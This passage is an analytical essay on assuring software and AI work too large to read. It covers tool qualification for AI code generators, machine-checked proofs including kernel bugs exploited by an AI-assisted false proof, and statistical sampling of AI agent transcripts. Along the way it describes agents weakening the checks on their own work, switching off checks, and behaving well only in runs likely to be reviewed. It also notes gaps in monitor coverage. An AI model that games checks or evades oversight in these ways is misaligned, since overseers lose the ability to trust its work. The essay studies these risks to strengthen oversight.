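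*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) applies the idea to Copilot, a language used at NASA for programs that monitor other systems (unrelated to the AI assistants). Proving the compiler correct would have taken considerable resources, so the team instead checks the compiled code against its specification. It does this by looking for a bisimulation, a pairing of the specification's states with the code's states in which each step of one matches a step of the other. Earlier versions of Copilot translated each specification in two ways and checked that the resulting programs were equivalent, but this check would miss a mistake common to both.

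Pothon takes several conditions for the checker from the supporting material in DO-330. The checker must cover every objective that applies to the output, and engineers must run it in the configuration they qualified. It should not share a fault with the generator, for example through a common software library. The generator must also be unable to interfere with the checker. An ordinary code generator doesn't alter other programs, but an AI coding agent with access to the laboratory's systems might change the checker's settings so that its own work passes.

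*Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025) describes a test that is useless because it depends on the code it is testing. A developer asks a language model to write a test for a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. The model's test calculates the expected temperature by calling the same function. The two answers always agree, so the test passes even if the function is wrong.

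Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, tried output checking on the design of part of an aircraft wing. An AI system wrote a program that produced the part's shape, and it passed 23 fixed checks at the first attempt. Conventional software then calculated the stresses. Some results looked favourable, but there was too little evidence that they would stay the same if the calculation divided the part into smaller pieces, so Tan's procedure referred them to an engineer instead of passing them.

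The study covers one design and doesn't claim that the part is safe, but it shows a sensible division of work. People decide in advance what counts as enough evidence, and they can't override that decision because a number looks good. Tan also stresses that a checker can be completely reliable about a formal rule that fails to capture what the engineers needed. The engineers' approval of the rule records their decision but doesn't prove that the rule is right.

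### Whether a language model could qualify

A language model that writes code for the most critical airborne software would have to be qualified at TQL-1, the strictest level in DO-330, if nobody verified the code. Seres, whose company sells AI tools for this kind of work, calls the DO-330 levels "currently not feasible for LLMs".

KCG's developers have written rules for how it should translate every element of the SCADE language, so a tester can check the generated code against those rules. No such rules exist for a request in English. If an engineer asks the model to make the training pipeline retry after a failed download, the request doesn't specify how many times to retry or what to do with a half-finished file. A tester has to decide what the request meant before judging the result. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an identical reissue of ISO/IEC TR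 5469, lists the lack of a specification written in advance among the problems of verifying AI systems. An engineer could write a complete specification for each task, but that would only let a tester check the code and wouldn't qualify the model that wrote it.

Language models also tend to give different answers to the same request. Charrier (2026), in *AI-Based Tooling*, a presentation from the software company Wind River, argues that their probabilistic results don't really fit a process built on predictability. The laboratory could remove much of this variation by fixing the model's random choices and its hardware. It may not need to, because two programs that differ only in their variable names can both be correct. The more serious problem is that a model that answers each request the same way every time may still get one right and fail on a slight rewording. Passing a test is then weak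 evidence that the model will handle similar requests correctly.

A laboratory that runs its own model can freeze the version, but it will probably want a better one within months. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) points out that each new version would need requalification, which is slow and expensive. When KCG's developers change one translation rule, they can work out which tests to repeat. Retraining a language model can change any part of its behaviour, so the laboratory would have to repeat every test. If the tests ran automatically, the main obstacle would be cost.

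Good tests are harder to obtain for a language model than for a code generator. The SCADE language has a few basic concepts and simple rules for combining them, so testers can cover the concepts and choose representative combinations. Pothon describes using tests of a qualified generator on representative input files to replace some of the testing of each product. Nobody has a comparable list of everything an engineer might ask a language model to do. The model could succeed on 10,000 past tasks and fail on a new kind, and it might behave differently if it detected that it was being tested.

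Standards bodies could relax the expectation of identical output and speed up requalification without losing much. They would find it harder to give up complete specifications and representative tests, which make a tool's past performance a good guide to its next output.

Human programmers would also fail on all of these points, because they interpret vague requests, vary from day to day, and change jobs. DO-178C therefore requires verification of their code, and it can treat an unqualified language model the same way. This rule is workable, but it means that someone must again read the 300,000 lines.

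A model that only searches for faults would be easier to qualify, since under criterion 3 it would need TQL-5, which treats the tool as a black box. The user would still have to write operational requirements that a test could confirm. "Finds every variable that the program reads before setting" is specific enough, unlike "notices anything dangerous", but conventional tools already do this.

### Rules for AI tools in 2025 and 2026

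The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has applied the existing rule to AI but has not yet explained how an AI tool could satisfy it. In a September paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that a tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. If people rely on the output without that verification, EASA wrote, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

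EASA's detailed proposals mostly concern AI that works in aircraft and air traffic control. It published its first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI in November 2025. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning and leaves generative AI, the kind that writes code, for a later extension. EASA says a draft guidance paper in June 2026 added reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists AI tools as a separate strand of the agency's work for 2024 to 2027.

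International standards are closer to addressing the question directly. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), from a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, notes that the draft of ISO 22440 has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. BSI, the British standards body, includes the use of AI to design, develop and verify safety functions in the scope of the ISO 22440 series. An aviation standard, ED-324/ARP6983, sets out how to develop machine-learning components. ELISA said the standard was due to be published at the end of 2026, and Tan still described it as a draft in October.

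For now, engineers mostly keep a person involved. Charrier considers this necessary until the qualification standard changes. Seres recommends labelling everything an AI system produces and recording whether someone has reviewed it, since a reviewer who can't tell AI-written requirements from human ones won't know what still needs checking.

*Generation and Verification* (2026) describes a coding assistant that the car-parts company AUMOVIO tried on live projects. Developers used its code-checking function more than any other, often on existing code. They did not fully trust the assistant's output, despite its good scores, and wanted to know where they could rely on its automatic verdicts.

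### When nobody understands the tool

With a qualified code generator such as KCG, people rely on understanding the tool and its specification instead of the output. KCG's developers understand the translation rules, and its users understand the model and the tool's limits. Few people read the generated C, but someone can explain why it matches the model. One team's work on the generator can serve many projects, although a misunderstanding by that team could put the same fault into all of them.

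The developers of a large language model know how they trained it, but they can't write out the rules by which it turns a request into code. If they sought qualification at TQL-1, they would have nothing to review in place of those rules. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) consider the understanding that assurance requires infeasible for machine learning at present. They recommend surrounding such components with simpler guards that engineers can understand and assure by conventional means. They accept that some guards will need AI too, for example to recognise other vehicles on a road, and that designers may also have to try to make the AI component more trustworthy.

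TQL-5 lets engineers trust a tool without understanding its inner workings, which gives some support to the view that justified confidence is enough. But this permission applies to tools that cannot insert errors, and it depends on people being able to state what the tool should find. They also need to understand the product well enough to know which checks remain if the tool misses something.

Some of the laboratory's code would suit this approach. A specification can require that a routine sort the training data without losing or duplicating a record, and a short program can check the result without anyone knowing how the language model wrote the routine. But the laboratory couldn't qualify a checker for the claim that a change to the pipeline will not make later models less safe, because nobody could write down exactly what the checker should accept. It would have to review such changes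 by hand, keep the AI system away from that part of the pipeline, or rely on test results that nobody can fully explain.

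## Proofs checked by machine and read by no one

Mathematicians can usually write down exactly what they want to prove, whereas the laboratory could not specify exactly what a checker should accept as a safe change to its pipeline. Mathematics is therefore the clearest case of justified confidence without reading. In November 2026, mathematicians gained a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers. At Fagan's pace of 150 lines an hour, one person would need about 65 working years to read it.

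### How a proof checker works

A proof checker is a program that verifies each step of a formal proof against fixed logical rules. Someone first writes the theorem in a formal language in which every symbol has one meaning. The proof is a chain of small steps, each applying a rule to something already established. For example, one rule allows a step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". The program can check that step by comparing a few lines of symbols, without any information about what A and B mean. A longer proof takes more computer time, but its steps are no harder to check.

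*Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), a set of lecture notes on the proof assistant of that name, describes the kernel, a small trusted part of the program that checks proofs from untrusted sources. A proof can come from a careful professor or a language model that guesses, because the kernel should reject any invalid step. Checking a code generator's output works the same way, but the kernel's rules are general enough for most of mathematics.

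*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes Lean as the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Its shared library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems in 2.5 million lines of code. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one new checker gets through the whole library in about 100 seconds.

### Whether a proof must be surveyable

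According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing the problem to nearly 2,000 cases and checking them with a computer. The computer check took more than a thousand hours, and nobody could repeat it by hand.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that a proof has to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can check it from beginning to end. In his view, mathematicians who accepted the four-color theorem were trusting an experiment with a machine. He imagined Martian mathematicians who admired a genius called Simon so much that they accepted "Simon says" as a justification, and he asked how an appeal to a computer differed. He thought that accepting the theorem changed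 what "proof" means, though he didn't think the theorem was false.

One difference is that people can inspect a program, rerun it and write another to compare. But scientists treat instruments in much the same way, so anyone who gives this answer accepts part of Tymoczko's point. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) describes mathematics as having moved towards the natural sciences, where well-conducted experiments count alongside theory. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem. Anyone who doubted the result could then rely on a general proof checker that other people also used and tested, instead of a program written for one theorem.

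### The dispute over proving programs correct

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked the idea of proving software correct in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians almost never see a complete formal deduction. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use the result in their own work, finding mistakes as they do so. A proof that a program meets its specification is long and dull, so nobody does any of this with it. De Millo and colleagues concluded that such a proof deserves little confidence.

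A good proof checker resolves much of this objection, because its kernel checks dull steps as thoroughly as interesting ones. People still need a social process, but they can focus it on the kernel and the shared definitions, which thousands of proofs use. De Millo and colleagues also objected that the specification of a real compiler or operating system fills volumes and nobody believes it is complete, and this objection has held up better.

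James Fetzer's *Program Verification* (1988) made a more philosophical argument, which provoked angry letters from computer scientists. It distinguished a program as an abstract object from the physical process of running it. A proof can show what will happen if the machine follows certain rules, but only observation can show that the machine follows them. CompCert's faulty description of its processor is a small example. Fetzer was right about this limit, but it is a poor reason to give up proofs, because testing alone leaves the same doubt about the hardware and many more about the program.

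The practical objection that machine-checked proofs take too much work is now much weaker. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean* that in early 2026 a general-purpose AI model converted zlib, a widely used compression library, to Lean and proved the new code correct for every possible input.

### Oranges and 200 terabytes

In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's pyramid of oranges. The proof combined hundreds of pages of text with large computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, appointed twelve referees, who reported after several years that they were 99 percent certain the proof was correct but could not check all the calculations. Hales then led a project to write a formal proof, which was finished in 2014. He estimates that it took about 20 work-years and is about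 500,000 lines long.

Unlike the Nimrod's reviewers, these referees were conscientious experts with plenty of time, but they still could not fully check the proof. The formal proof gave mathematicians more confidence than the referees could.

In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled whether one can colour every whole number red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple is all one colour. A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, in which the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third. Such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824, but adding 7,825 makes it impossible. The computer's proof of the impossibility took up 200 terabytes.

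A mathematician can learn a good deal about spheres from the written part of Hales's proof. The triples proof is mostly a record of colourings that fail, and it gives no memorable reason why the limit is 7,825. A program can still check it, and proofs can even be written so that a few random spot checks are enough.

### AI-written proofs in 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, written by an internal AI model. It withdrew three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

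About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the three with the error did not, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard. The code could also mislead a reader. For about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194 claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its code proves a corollary from later in the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result.

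Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September. Its model wrote 13 million lines in 11 days, about 26 times the length of the Kepler proof. The argument follows a 1995 account of the proof by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor (Xena's *FLT*, 2026), so specialists already knew why the theorem was true.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November as Lean code, with no paper to guide readers. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he first said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and that the real figure was 60,000.

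A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted an exported copy of the proof, which could not run any malicious code hidden in the original. This was a social process of the kind De Millo and colleagues wanted, except that the participants did not examine the argument itself.

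If an AI system wrote a five-page proof, a specialist could work through it, find the main idea and try it on other problems. Nobody can do that with 17 million lines of Lean, and 60,000 pages of prose would be little better.

### What a correct proof can lack

In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard on the Riemann hypothesis: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Knowing why would show mathematicians which ideas the result depends on and which related statements they might now be able to prove. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) gives the example of Niels Abel, who proved in the 1820s that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree. Mathematicians have largely forgotten his proof, but they still use the theory of Évariste Galois, which explains when an equation has such a solution.

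Terence Tao made a similar argument in his lecture *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026). As McBurnett quotes him, Tao wants mathematicians to put less emphasis on being first to a proof and more on "proof digestion", which includes explaining, refereeing and publishing proofs, and ends with giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof". In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), the number theorist who writes the blog Persiflage responded to the news with "Amazing!" and looked forward to learning the proof as people come to understand it.

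De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof must be shareable, intelligible and a source of insight. This is close to Tymoczko's position. These criteria may describe well what mathematicians want, but the Riemann hypothesis is true whether or not the 17 million lines count as a proof, and someone who only needs to know that it is true can rely on the checkers.

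An engineer usually needs to know more than whether a proof passes, because systems change. If the laboratory edits a program and its old proof no longer passes, the checker can report which step fails, but not whether the edit was dangerous or the proof merely needs repair.

### What a checker leaves to people

**The statement.** Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove this version, so someone would soon notice the mistake. A wrong statement that happens to be true is more dangerous. Suppose the laboratory wants a monitor to record everything its agent does, and an engineer writes the requirement as "whenever the monitor is running, it records every command". A program that never starts the monitor satisfies this requirement. The proof that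 it does would be correct and every checker would accept it, but the laboratory would have no records.

Someone who read that one sentence carefully could spot the gap, but other formal statements can be too long to read comfortably. A recent formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needs over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The essential definitions for a machine-checked classification of finite simple groups take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of these definitions. He considered the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement was right, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) warns that formalising mathematics badly would probably do lasting damage.

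Every proof starts from axioms, which are assumptions that nobody has proved. Hales explains that Lean's axioms correspond closely to standard set theory with some extra assumptions about very large infinite sets. Few mathematicians worry about these, but an author can add new axioms, including the theorem itself, so a reviewer has to check which ones a proof uses. A proof about a safety system might also depend on assumptions about how fast a valve closes or how often a sensor fails, which are much easier to get wrong than Lean's axioms.

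In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. According to the conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you always reach 1. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the disproof exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel. An independent checker, nanoda, did make that check, but the version in use had an unrelated bug, and the false proof got past both checkers. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the kernel because its programmer had carried over that part of the design.

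Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that passed a proof assistant's own kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI system had found more faults in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. A second checker is evidently worth having, but two checkers with different bugs protect less well against an author who searches for an invalid proof that passes both than against one who makes honest mistakes. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, wrote that he had not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked to.

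Claude, under Breitner's close supervision, has since written a checker called con-leche, along with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem if set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked that proof. A fault in Lean's compiler could still undermine con-leche, so Breitner also used AI to translate it into the programming language Rust. De Moura considers it very unlikely that the same compiler bug would affect both versions. Both accepted the Riemann proof, so it would now take a remarkable coincidence for the kernel to have accepted it in error.

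Bloomfield and Rushby quote the computer scientist Cliff Jones, who wrote that mathematics can show that a program satisfies a formal specification but not that the specification does anything useful. Bloomfield adds that even with proved software, people need to know whether the models behind the proof apply to the actual system. This question doesn't arise for the Riemann hypothesis, because it makes no claim about anything outside mathematics.

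### How much of a safety case can be formal

John Rushby's *Formalism in Safety Cases* (2010) proposes writing some of a safety case's reasoning in formal logic so that a program can check it. Reviewers could then concentrate on whether the premises are true. They could also remove an assumption and see which conclusions no longer follow, which is laborious to do by hand in a case with 400 claims.

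Patrick Graydon, the NASA researcher who criticised confidence calculations with Holloway, questioned such proposals in *Formal Assurance Arguments* (2015). He found little evidence that formalising an argument improves it enough to justify the cost, and he worried that using formal logic would limit the audience to people who can read it. A ship's captain or a maintenance engineer may know that an assumption is false but miss it when it is written in symbols.

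A program that checks logic would also miss many of the faults that matter. The European airspace case, for example, would have omitted the handover from one controller to another even if it had been written in perfect formal logic.

Most safety arguments are inductive, so their conclusions can be false even when their evidence is true. The laboratory's agent may behave well in a million tests and still behave badly in the real pipeline. A mathematician can prove something about every whole number because the definition settles what a whole number is, but nobody has a definition that settles everything the agent will meet.

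An author can turn an inductive step into a deductive one by adding a premise, such as "an agent that passes these tests will behave well in the pipeline". The conclusion then follows, and any doubt about the step becomes doubt about the premise. Bloomfield and Rushby use this method to make each step imply its conclusion, which also gives reviewers a stated premise to challenge. They ask for premises that are reasonable or plausible rather than certain, and accept that the conclusion will be no more certain than its premises.

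This is a sensible discipline, but it leaves little for a program to check. In Bloomfield and Rushby's method, a tool can confirm that the argument has a single top claim, that all its parts connect, and that each branch ends in evidence or a stated assumption. People have to decide whether to believe the premises. Graydon's doubts apply less here because Bloomfield and Rushby write the claims in ordinary language.

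Safety cases put the heavy mathematics in the supporting evidence. An engineering team proves that a piece of code satisfies its specification, and the safety case cites the result, along with reasons to trust the proof tools. An AI laboratory could do this for claims such as "the agent's account cannot change the scoring program" or "the pipeline never loses a training record". Suppose 100 of the 400 claims in its safety case are like these. AI could write the proofs, however long, and a reviewer who spent half an hour on each formal statement would finish in 50 hours. The reviewer would still have to check the assumptions about the operating system and the hardware, but would not need to read the code or the proofs.

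The claims about the agent's behaviour are much harder to verify this way. Nobody has written a formal statement of "the agent does not try to weaken the checks on its own work" that covers every way the agent could do so, and without one a proof checker has nothing to check. The laboratory must rely on its million transcripts for those claims.

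## Sampling evidence too large to read in full

Reading all of the laboratory's transcripts would take one person about 48 working years. Sampling means examining some of the evidence and inferring the state of the rest. It can show with fairly little reading that faults are rare, but showing that there are none can take nearly as long as reading everything.

Sampling works best when the items are chosen at random. A random sample from a million transcripts tends to contain about the same proportion of bad ones as the full set. The precision depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the total number of transcripts, so a random sample of 3,000 is about as informative for ten million transcripts as for one million.

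### How financial auditors sample

Auditors have long had to judge accounts that contain more transactions than they can check. British auditors follow the FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the national version of an international standard. Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow the PCAOB's *AS 2315*. The two standards share most of their ideas:

- The **population** is everything the auditor wants to draw a conclusion about, such as all of a year's sales invoices.
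- The **sampling unit** is one item in the population. It can be an invoice, or a single pound of the invoiced total, which gives large invoices a greater chance of selection.
- The **tolerable error** is the most error the auditor is prepared to accept. It may be a sum of money, or a rate, such as 5 percent of payments lacking a required signature.
- **Sampling risk** is the risk that the sample leads to a different conclusion from the one the auditor would have reached by checking every item in the same way.

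Sampling risk can lead an auditor to reject sound accounts, which mostly creates extra work, or to accept faulty ones, which is worse. A larger sample reduces both risks, but it does not reduce non-sampling risk, which includes choosing the wrong test and examining a false document without noticing that it is false.

Auditors must also project the errors they find onto the whole population. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor checks every twentieth item in a population of 1,000 and finds $3,000 of overstatements in those 50 items. The projected overstatement is 20 times as large, or $60,000. If the tolerable error were $50,000, the auditor could not accept the account on this evidence.

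Some of the FRC's rules would suit the laboratory well. If an auditor cannot check a selected item, for example because the paperwork is lost, it counts as an error. The auditor must investigate the cause of each error, and may treat an error as a one-off only if highly certain that it does not represent the rest. The PCAOB adds that discovering fraud ordinarily calls for a broader reassessment than discovering a mistake. Likewise, a transcript in which the agent deliberately switches off a check should worry the laboratory more than one in which it misspells a file name, even though each counts as one bad transcript.

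Auditors seldom rely on a sample alone. In the PCAOB's rough model, the overall risk of missing a serious error is the product of four risks: that the error occurs, that the company's own controls miss it, that the auditor's other checks miss it, and that the sample misses it. Suppose the auditor accepts an overall risk of 5 percent, assumes that errors will occur, and expects the controls to miss half of them and the other checks to miss 30 percent. The acceptable risk that the sample misses an error is then 0.05 / (1 × 0.5 × 0.3), or about 33 percent, so the sample can be quite small.

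The multiplication is safe only if the checks fail independently. At the laboratory, a transcript that fools the automatic monitor may well fool a human reader for the same reason, so the assessor should be slow to accept a smaller sample just because there is a monitor.

### The number of items to read

Suppose a share *p* of the items is faulty and the reviewer notices every fault. One random item is sound with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* random items are all sound with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one faulty item, the probability of drawing none has to be 5 percent:

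(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The reviewer needs to sample 59 items if 5 percent are faulty, 299 if 1 percent are, and 2,995 if 0.1 percent are. The first figure matches the PCAOB's example, in which an auditor who finds no deviations in 60 items may conclude that the risk of the true rate exceeding 5 percent is acceptably low.

A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answers. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and that of 1 − *p* is very close to −*p* when *p* is small, so *n* is about 3/*p*. Equivalently, if *n* items contain no faults, the faulty share is probably no more than 3/*n*. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand publicised the rule in 1983 for medical trials in which no patient had suffered a particular side effect.

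"Probably" here means only that if the faulty share were above 3/*n*, fewer than about one sample in twenty would contain no faults. A reader's confidence should also depend on what they believed beforehand and which alternatives they are comparing. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for tests that try to provoke an AI model into harmful output. For someone undecided between harm rates of 0.1 percent and 0.05 percent, 520 harmless responses lower the odds of the higher rate by only 23 percent. A regulator who initially considers the two rates equally likely, and a wrongful release a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, would need about 9,200 harmless responses to approve release.

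The formula also assumes a perfect reviewer. If the reviewer notices only a share *s* of the faults, a random item leads to a discovery with probability *p* × *s*, so the sample must be larger. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, planned their samples of AI agents' transcripts this way. They calculated that to rule out a fault rate of 5 percent, a perfect reviewer must read 59 transcripts without finding a fault, and a reviewer who misses half the faults must read 119. They assume that someone confirms each suspected fault, so false alarms do not affect the result.

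### A million transcripts

The laboratory's assessor could read 3,000 random transcripts in about 250 hours. If all of them were clean, the rule of three would put the faulty share at no more than about 0.1 percent, but a million transcripts could still include up to about 1,000 faulty ones.

Now suppose only ten of the million transcripts are bad. Each has a 0.3 percent chance of being in the sample, so the assessor has about a 3 percent chance of drawing at least one (1 − 0.997^10). To raise that to 95 percent, the assessor must draw about 259,000 transcripts, or 25.9 percent of the total. A reviewer who notices 70 percent of faults would need about 370,000 to have the same chance of finding one.

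| Bad transcripts in the million | Sample for a 95% chance of finding one, if the reviewer notices every fault | Sample if the reviewer notices 70% of faults | Reading time at 70%, five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,300 | 360 hours |
| 100 | 30,000 | 42,000 | 2 working years |
| 10 | 259,000 | 370,000 | 18 working years |
| 1 | 950,000 | Not achievable | 48 working years for a 70% chance |

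Sampling therefore suits a claim about a rate, such as "the agent leaves temporary files behind in fewer than one run in a thousand". Reviewers can support that claim with a few weeks of reading, and a few undiscovered exceptions do little harm. Sampling fails for a claim that something has never happened, such as "the agent has never tried to switch off a check". A single bad transcript would disprove it, and reviewers can't read enough clean ones to come close to establishing it.

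Kaur's figures show the same asymmetry. If the suspected rate of harmful responses is 1 percent, a clean result in a test of 520 prompts is somewhat stronger evidence than one harmful response. If the suspected rate is 0.01 percent, one harmful response is about 26 times as informative as a clean result.

The PCAOB's reasoning leads to the same conclusion about the laboratory's stronger claim. Auditors may accept some uncertainty where the cost of checking everything outweighs the harm a wrong conclusion could do. Otherwise, their only alternative under the standard is to examine all the data. Even a full examination would not be enough for the laboratory with a reviewer who misses 30 percent of faults. The laboratory would do better to remove the agent's permission to switch off the check, and then verify the permission settings, so that its case no longer depends on the agent never having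 tried.

### From the transcripts to the agent

A random sample of the million transcripts is evidence about the full million, but the executive has to decide what the agent may do next, in a pipeline that the tests only imitate.

Kaur points out that a clean result on test inputs places no upper limit on the harm rate in real use unless something links the test inputs to real use. All the harm might come from a kind of request that is common in use and almost absent from the test. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real messages to chatbots and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the real messages. This shows that the tests differ from ordinary use, but not how far they differ from the real attacks their designers were trying to imitate.

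Test writers often produce thousands of tasks from a few templates, and an agent that behaves well on one version of a task will usually behave well on the next. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of similar items in each group and *ρ* measures how closely their results agree. If the 3,000 transcripts fell into groups of 25 with a modest *ρ* of 0.1, they would provide only as much evidence about new tasks as about 880 independent transcripts. The 3,000 would still be a fair sample of the million, because they were drawn at random.

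Assessors also have to be careful about the sampling unit. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. Kaur notes that the company collected five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. That figure matters most to users, because they receive individual responses. Similarly, when an expert tries a hundred attacks and adapts each to the last answer, the whole series is one trial.

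*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) presents a method for predicting a model's behaviour in large-scale use from a small test. It estimates the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, then uses the highest of these probabilities to predict the highest probability among the far larger number of queries that users will send. This could warn a developer about behaviour too rare to appear in testing. The prediction depends on future queries resembling past ones, so it would be least reliable for the laboratory if the real pipeline contains kinds of work that the tests left out.

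### Which items to read

In a simple random sample, every item has the same chance of selection. An auditor can often do better by stratifying, or dividing the population into groups and sampling each separately. The FRC gives the example of an account in which 20 percent of the items make up 90 percent of the value. The auditor may sample that group heavily but can project the results only onto that group, and needs some other basis for a conclusion about the rest.

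Auditors also examine every item for which they consider sampling risk unacceptable. Suppose the agent had permission to change its own monitoring in 4,000 of the million test runs. Reading all 4,000 would take about 330 hours and would be a much better use of that time than reading 4,000 random transcripts in which the agent could do little damage.

A risk-targeted sample focuses on the items most likely to be bad. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests looking at runs with error messages, runs that nearly reached their length limit, and successful runs that took suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found a shortcut. *Hodoscope* (2026) offers a way to compare such methods by measuring what share of a log a reviewer has to inspect, in a given order, before reaching the first confirmed misbehaviour.

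Targeting is the best way to find examples, but it cannot show how many faults remain outside the target. Mohl and colleagues combined it with random selection. They used AI models to flag suspicious transcripts, then aimed to have people read 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). In their estimates, they weighted each transcript that a person read to represent all the similar ones that nobody read.

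Applied to the laboratory, with some invented results, the method works like this:

| | Flagged by the monitor | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Read by people | 500 | 500 |
| Found to be bad | 50 | 1 |
| Each one read stands for | 20 | 1,980 |
| Estimated number of bad ones | 1,000 | 1,980 |

The single bad transcript found in the unflagged group adds more to the estimate than the 50 found in the flagged group. An estimate based on one discovery is very uncertain, but even if the reviewers had found none, by the rule of three the unflagged group could still have contained up to nearly 6,000 bad transcripts. A laboratory that reads only what its monitor flags would never find the bad transcripts in the unflagged group.

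AI developers currently do something close to this. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that monitors on Anthropic's most-used internal platform flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and that people read about 50. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flagged transcripts before the company picks those 50, so the 50 are not a random sample even of the flagged transcripts. Pistillo and colleagues infer from the published flag rate that there are 50 to 100 million transcripts a week in total. If the company also read 3,000 of these at random and found no bad ones, there could still be 50,000 to 100,000 bad ones every week.

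All these calculations depend on how many faults the reviewers miss, which is hard to estimate well. Mohl and colleagues wanted about 100 confirmed faults to measure how reliably their AI models spotted them. If one transcript in ten were faulty, people would have to read about 1,000 to find that many. At the one-in-a-thousand rate discussed above, they would have to read about 100,000.

Planting faults is quicker. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting deliberate flaws in AI agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers behind them, much as American airport security shows screeners fake weapons on their X-ray displays. They found published tests of this kind for monitors but none for human reviewers. The planted faults would need to resemble real ones, and reviewers who suspect a test may be unusually alert.

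Whoever produces the evidence must not be able to predict which items the assessor will choose. A bookkeeper who knows that the auditor opens every invoice above £10,000 can write a false one for £9,900. At the laboratory, both the safety team and the agent produce evidence. If the agent could read the selection program, or recognise the kind of run that people usually review, it might behave well only in the runs likely to be reviewed. Some models can already detect when they are being tested.

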